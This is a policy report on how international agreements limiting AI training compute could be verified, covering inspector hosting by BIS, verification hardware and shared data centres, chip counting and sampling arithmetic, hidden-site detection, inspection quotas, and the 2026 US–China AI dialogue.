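### BIS as host to foreign inspectors

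Foreign inspectors need somebody in the host country to collect declarations, arrange entry and deal with companies. BIS does most of this work for Chemical Weapons Convention inspections at private American companies. The State Department is the official contact for the treaty, and the Defense Department hosts visits to its own sites.

BIS collects yearly reports from companies that make or use certain chemicals. When the OPCW selects a commercial plant, it usually gives two or five days' notice, depending on the chemicals. BIS sends a team that prepares the company, escorts the inspectors and helps protect trade secrets. If the company refuses entry, the government can ask a court for a warrant. BIS does similar work when the IAEA visits some private sites with nuclear-related activities.

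BIS would therefore be an obvious host for AI inspections, since it also knows the chips and many of the companies. But its records mostly cover exports, and the Chip Security Act would not change that. American officials would therefore need a domestic register before they could declare the country's own chips.

Congress also limited chemical weapons inspections. The President can refuse one on national security grounds, and inspectors may not send samples to laboratories outside the United States. American negotiators would probably want similar exceptions for AI inspections, and the other side would then want them too.

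### Hardware and a shared data centre

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, contains the most developed plan for proving compliance without revealing secrets. The report makes four pessimistic assumptions: developers can split training among distant data centres with little loss, better algorithms quickly reduce the computing needed, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty might have to cover even that work.

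They conclude that states can already verify agreements to pool resources towards a common goal. States cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could with about five years of serious effort. Even then, rules on AI-enabled weapons would be very hard to check, because the devices move around and armies do not want foreigners examining them.

One proposal for data centres combines special-purpose verification hardware with a "mutually verified data center" that both sides trust to run private computations. In one possible check, the hardware would keep a signed record of what the chips compute. The developer would send encrypted data from randomly chosen parts of a run to the shared centre, which would repeat the computation and release only whether the result matches the record, so neither government would see the other's model.

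Both governments would have to inspect the shared centre's chips, software and construction before trusting it, and someone would have to guard it afterwards, perhaps a jointly staffed operator in a neutral country. Foreign inspectors would need little routine access to secret material under this plan. However, two rival intelligence services would each have to believe that the other had not compromised the machine room, and it is hard to see how either could be sure.

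### Inspectors in place of unfinished technology

Scher and Thiergart wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. They assume that governments badly want an agreement and that any cheater would be a well-resourced state. Most of the technology they reviewed needs years of development, but they found that physical access can often replace it.

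Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but remote location checks need chips that protect their secret keys better. Under limits on training, a data centre would record its chips' work and show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. Verifiers would repeat some of the declared work, but this requires trusted computers, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

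They are more hopeful about restricting the connections between chips. Chips in a group of 128 could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with other groups. The outside connection would carry enough data to answer users' questions, but too little to combine thousands of chips efficiently for training. An inspector could check the cables without reading any code.

This approach needs a large inspectorate with long-term access. If 100 data centres each needed 30 resident inspectors, as Votkinsk did, the total would be 3,000, about ten times as many as the IAEA has. Cameras would reduce the number, but governments would still have to admit foreigners to some of their most sensitive buildings.

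### "How to Catch a GPU"

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory compared eight proposals for international agreements, including the two above. They divided the work into three tasks: preventing monitored chips from being used in ways that break the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored buildings, and finding chips that are already hidden. They asked at what facility size each task becomes impractical.

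They argue that the first two tasks remain feasible as facilities shrink because inspectors monitor known chips individually and few companies can make new ones. Hidden chips are the weak point because smaller sites are harder to detect. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling equipment, which satellites can see. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container.

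The evidence for the limit of 10,000 is thin. It comes from one openly published test, in which a program found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones in the sample. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but the figure is based on the assumption that nobody is trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

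Their confidence about monitored chips also depends on moving every relevant chip into a supervised building where inspectors can switch off the power. Only one of the eight proposals requires this. Seven would use on-site inspectors and six would allow challenge inspections, so the proposals agree more on using inspectors than on the conditions at the sites they would inspect.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, and for new chips this is probably right. Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. They think much of the remainder could be traced too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If no more chips went missing, these would matter less as they aged. Until then,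 an agreement needs both chip tracking and searches for secret data centres.

The study does not cover who would run the system and settle disputes. Any operator would need chip makers' production records, inspectors in data centres and some access to national intelligence. An international agency could get the records and inspectors under a treaty, but governments would be reluctant to give it access to their intelligence.

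### A training cap between two states

Suppose states A and B agree that nobody in either country may use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Each state has 200,000 H100s. They set up a joint commission with equal numbers of staff from each state, and each appoints a national authority to deal with its own companies. Here is how A would show that it is complying.

Companies in A first report to A's authority the location, owner and serial number of every AI chip, and any planned training run above 10^25 operations. The authority checks the reports and sends them to the commission. B can compare the reported number of chips with chip makers' sales records, but if the chips come from Taiwan or South Korea, which are not parties to the agreement, B would need those governments' help.

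Next, B's inspectors check that the declared chips are there. They need to know how many missing chips would matter. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, one H100 does about 1.25 × 10^22 operations a year:

10^26 ÷ (1.25 × 10^22) = 8,000 chips

A could exceed the cap in a year with 8,000 H100s, or 4% of its declared stock. By the sampling formula for serial numbers, inspectors who test 74 randomly chosen servers a year have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing if 4% are gone. With 8-bit numbers, 4,000 chips would be enough to exceed the cap, and inspectors would need to test about 149 servers for the same chance of detection. This would still take a small team only a few weeks, provided that the inspectors can reach any declared site.

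A's declared chips are a bigger problem. Without being moved, they can together do about 2.5 × 10^27 operations a year, which is 25 times the cap. One forbidden run would take only 4% of their working time, so A has to account convincingly for more than 96% of it, which is much harder than counting servers.

Restricting the connections between chips would reduce the inspectors' work. Suppose A puts 150,000 of its chips into separate groups of 128 to answer users' questions. Each group would need about 63 years to reach 10^26 operations. As long as the connections between groups remain slow, inspectors could check the cables and concentrate their accounting on the other 50,000 chips. Those chips could still break the cap about six times a year, so A would have to account for roughly 84% of their time. Better methods of training over slow connections would weaken this safeguard, so the commission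 would have to test it regularly.

Then B's satellites spot unusual cooling equipment on a small building that A has not declared. B asks for a challenge inspection. A brings the inspectors to the fence within 36 hours and lets them watch the exits and the electricity meter. Before letting them inside, A may cover screens and remove documents, but it may not remove computers. If the inspectors find 3,000 undeclared H100s, A might claim that a university uses them for weather forecasts and forgot to report them.

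The commission investigates, but its members split evenly. The dispute goes to the two heads of government, and if they fail to settle it, B can suspend its own obligations. A neutral technical panel could establish how many chips were there and what their logs showed, but B would still have to decide whether the omission was an accident.

| Step | A's national authority | Joint commission | B's government |
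|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Collects and checks company reports | Keeps the register | Compares it with its own intelligence |
| Chip count | Escorts inspectors | Chooses servers at random | Supplies inspectors |
| Monitoring | Enforces the rules on companies | Runs cameras and checks accounts | Receives the results |
| Challenge inspection | Arranges entry and protects secrets | Organises the visit | Names the site and supplies inspectors |
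| Dispute | Explains the discrepancy | Investigates and reports | Decides how to respond |

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could be the national authority, with technical help from CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models. China could give the job to its internet regulator or to its Ministry of Commerce, which already schedules BIS's visits to check on exported goods.

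An agreement with many members might work better with inspectors employed by an international agency, as at the IAEA, because small countries cannot afford their own and a multinational team raises less suspicion of spying. Two rivals would probably prefer the INF model, in which each country's inspectors visit the other's sites. Each would trust its own inspectors more than an agency's, although it would also have to admit the other's.

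### Secrets and the inspectors' equipment

Inspectors from one country might learn where another country keeps its best models, how its chips are connected and which buildings its army uses. Chemical weapons inspectors face a milder version of this problem. Under their "managed access" rules, the host can cover equipment and limit what inspectors see. But if the host can hide anything it calls secret, it can also hide a forbidden training run.

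The agreement could exempt military data centres, but then A could move the forbidden run into one. A better compromise would be to count every chip and limit the size of military clusters, without inspecting what they compute. An exempt cluster capped at 800 H100s would need ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The limit works only if A cannot connect its exempt clusters to each other, so inspectors would also have to see the cables there.

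Inspection equipment can cause disputes. The host government will worry that the inspectors' camera or meter secretly transmits data, and the inspectors will worry that the host has altered it. At Votkinsk, the United States and the Soviet Union argued over an American X-ray machine for checking sealed missile containers, and in March 1990 Soviet officials let several missiles leave without a scan. One remedy is to build a batch of identical devices, let each side pick some at random to take home and dismantle, and install the rest. This is slow and expensive, but neither side has to trust the other's description of the device.

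### Sites that nobody declared

The danger of a hidden site depends on the cap. The table shows how long a hidden cluster of H100s would take to reach different compute totals, again assuming 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation.

| Hidden H100s | 10^24 operations | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
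| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training runs above a fixed limit: one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. A site with 1,000 H100s, which satellites would probably miss, could exceed 10^24 FLOP in a month but would need 80 years to exceed 10^27. The 10^27 limit would therefore be much easier to verify, but it would permit far more powerful models.

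The cap in our example falls in between. A hidden site with 8,000 H100s would exceed it in a year and might be just small enough for satellites to miss, so B would also need informants, electricity records or shipping data. If new algorithms achieved the same results with a tenth of the computing, the states would have to lower the cap to 10^25 to prevent the same models from being trained. A hidden site with 800 chips could then exceed the cap in a year.

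Country A could also train models abroad, for example through a company based in A that rents chips in Malaysia, where inspectors who can visit only A and B can't go. To cover such runs, the agreement would have to count runs by who orders them as well as where they happen, and the host country would have to admit inspectors or hand over usage records.

### Three visits or seven

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. They had reduced their demand to seven inspections a year, but the Soviet Union, which considered inspections a cover for spying, offered at most three. The three countries could not agree, so they banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and underground testing continued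 for decades.

Under an AI agreement, the difference between three and seven inspection visits a year would matter much more if good intelligence had narrowed down where to look. Suppose an inspecting country has a list of 100 suspicious buildings, one of which contains a hidden cluster, and has no idea which is the most likely. Three visits give it a 3% chance of finding the cluster that year and seven give it a 7% chance, neither of which is much use. If intelligence narrows the list to ten buildings, the chances rise to 30% and 70%.

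Negotiators could spend months on the number of visits and gain less than they would from better electricity records. They could also make the number less contentious by not counting against the quota any visit that finds undeclared chips, since that visit was clearly justified. The inspected country would lose nothing from this rule unless it cheated or kept poor records. The INF Treaty also had fixed quotas, but they covered declared sites, so inspectors didn't have to guess which building to visit.

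### What the US–China dialogue has produced

On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The proposal did not cover chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry later described the AI talks as the first of their kind, held as part of wider trade negotiations, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the talks, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

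After President Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official statements. Neither quoted passage mentions verification, inspections, the exchange of information about chips, or a limit on training.

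The statements also leave "incident" undefined. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether it covers a stolen model or a market crash, and who would staff the line in each country. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. California already requires such reports, but they go to a state office that has no channel to Beijing.

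The plans for the next round were also modest. In the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天 expected talks on how to grade risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to involve other countries. It wanted consequences for a government that failed to report. Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release. Those comparisons could eventually help inspectors, because the two countries would need to agree on what counts as a dangerous model before they could ban one.

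Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The promise does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The promise would be exceptionally hard to verify, because an inspector who found a person at the controls could not tell whether that person made decisions or merely pressed a button when the computer recommended it.

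The governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. Trump and Xi were due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

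An incident channel can still be a useful start. In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices linked by a permanent line. When the INF Treaty took effect the following year, they used that line to announce inspections and report missile movements. An AI channel with trained staff at both ends could carry declarations and inspection requests in the same way, if the two governments ever agreed to make them.
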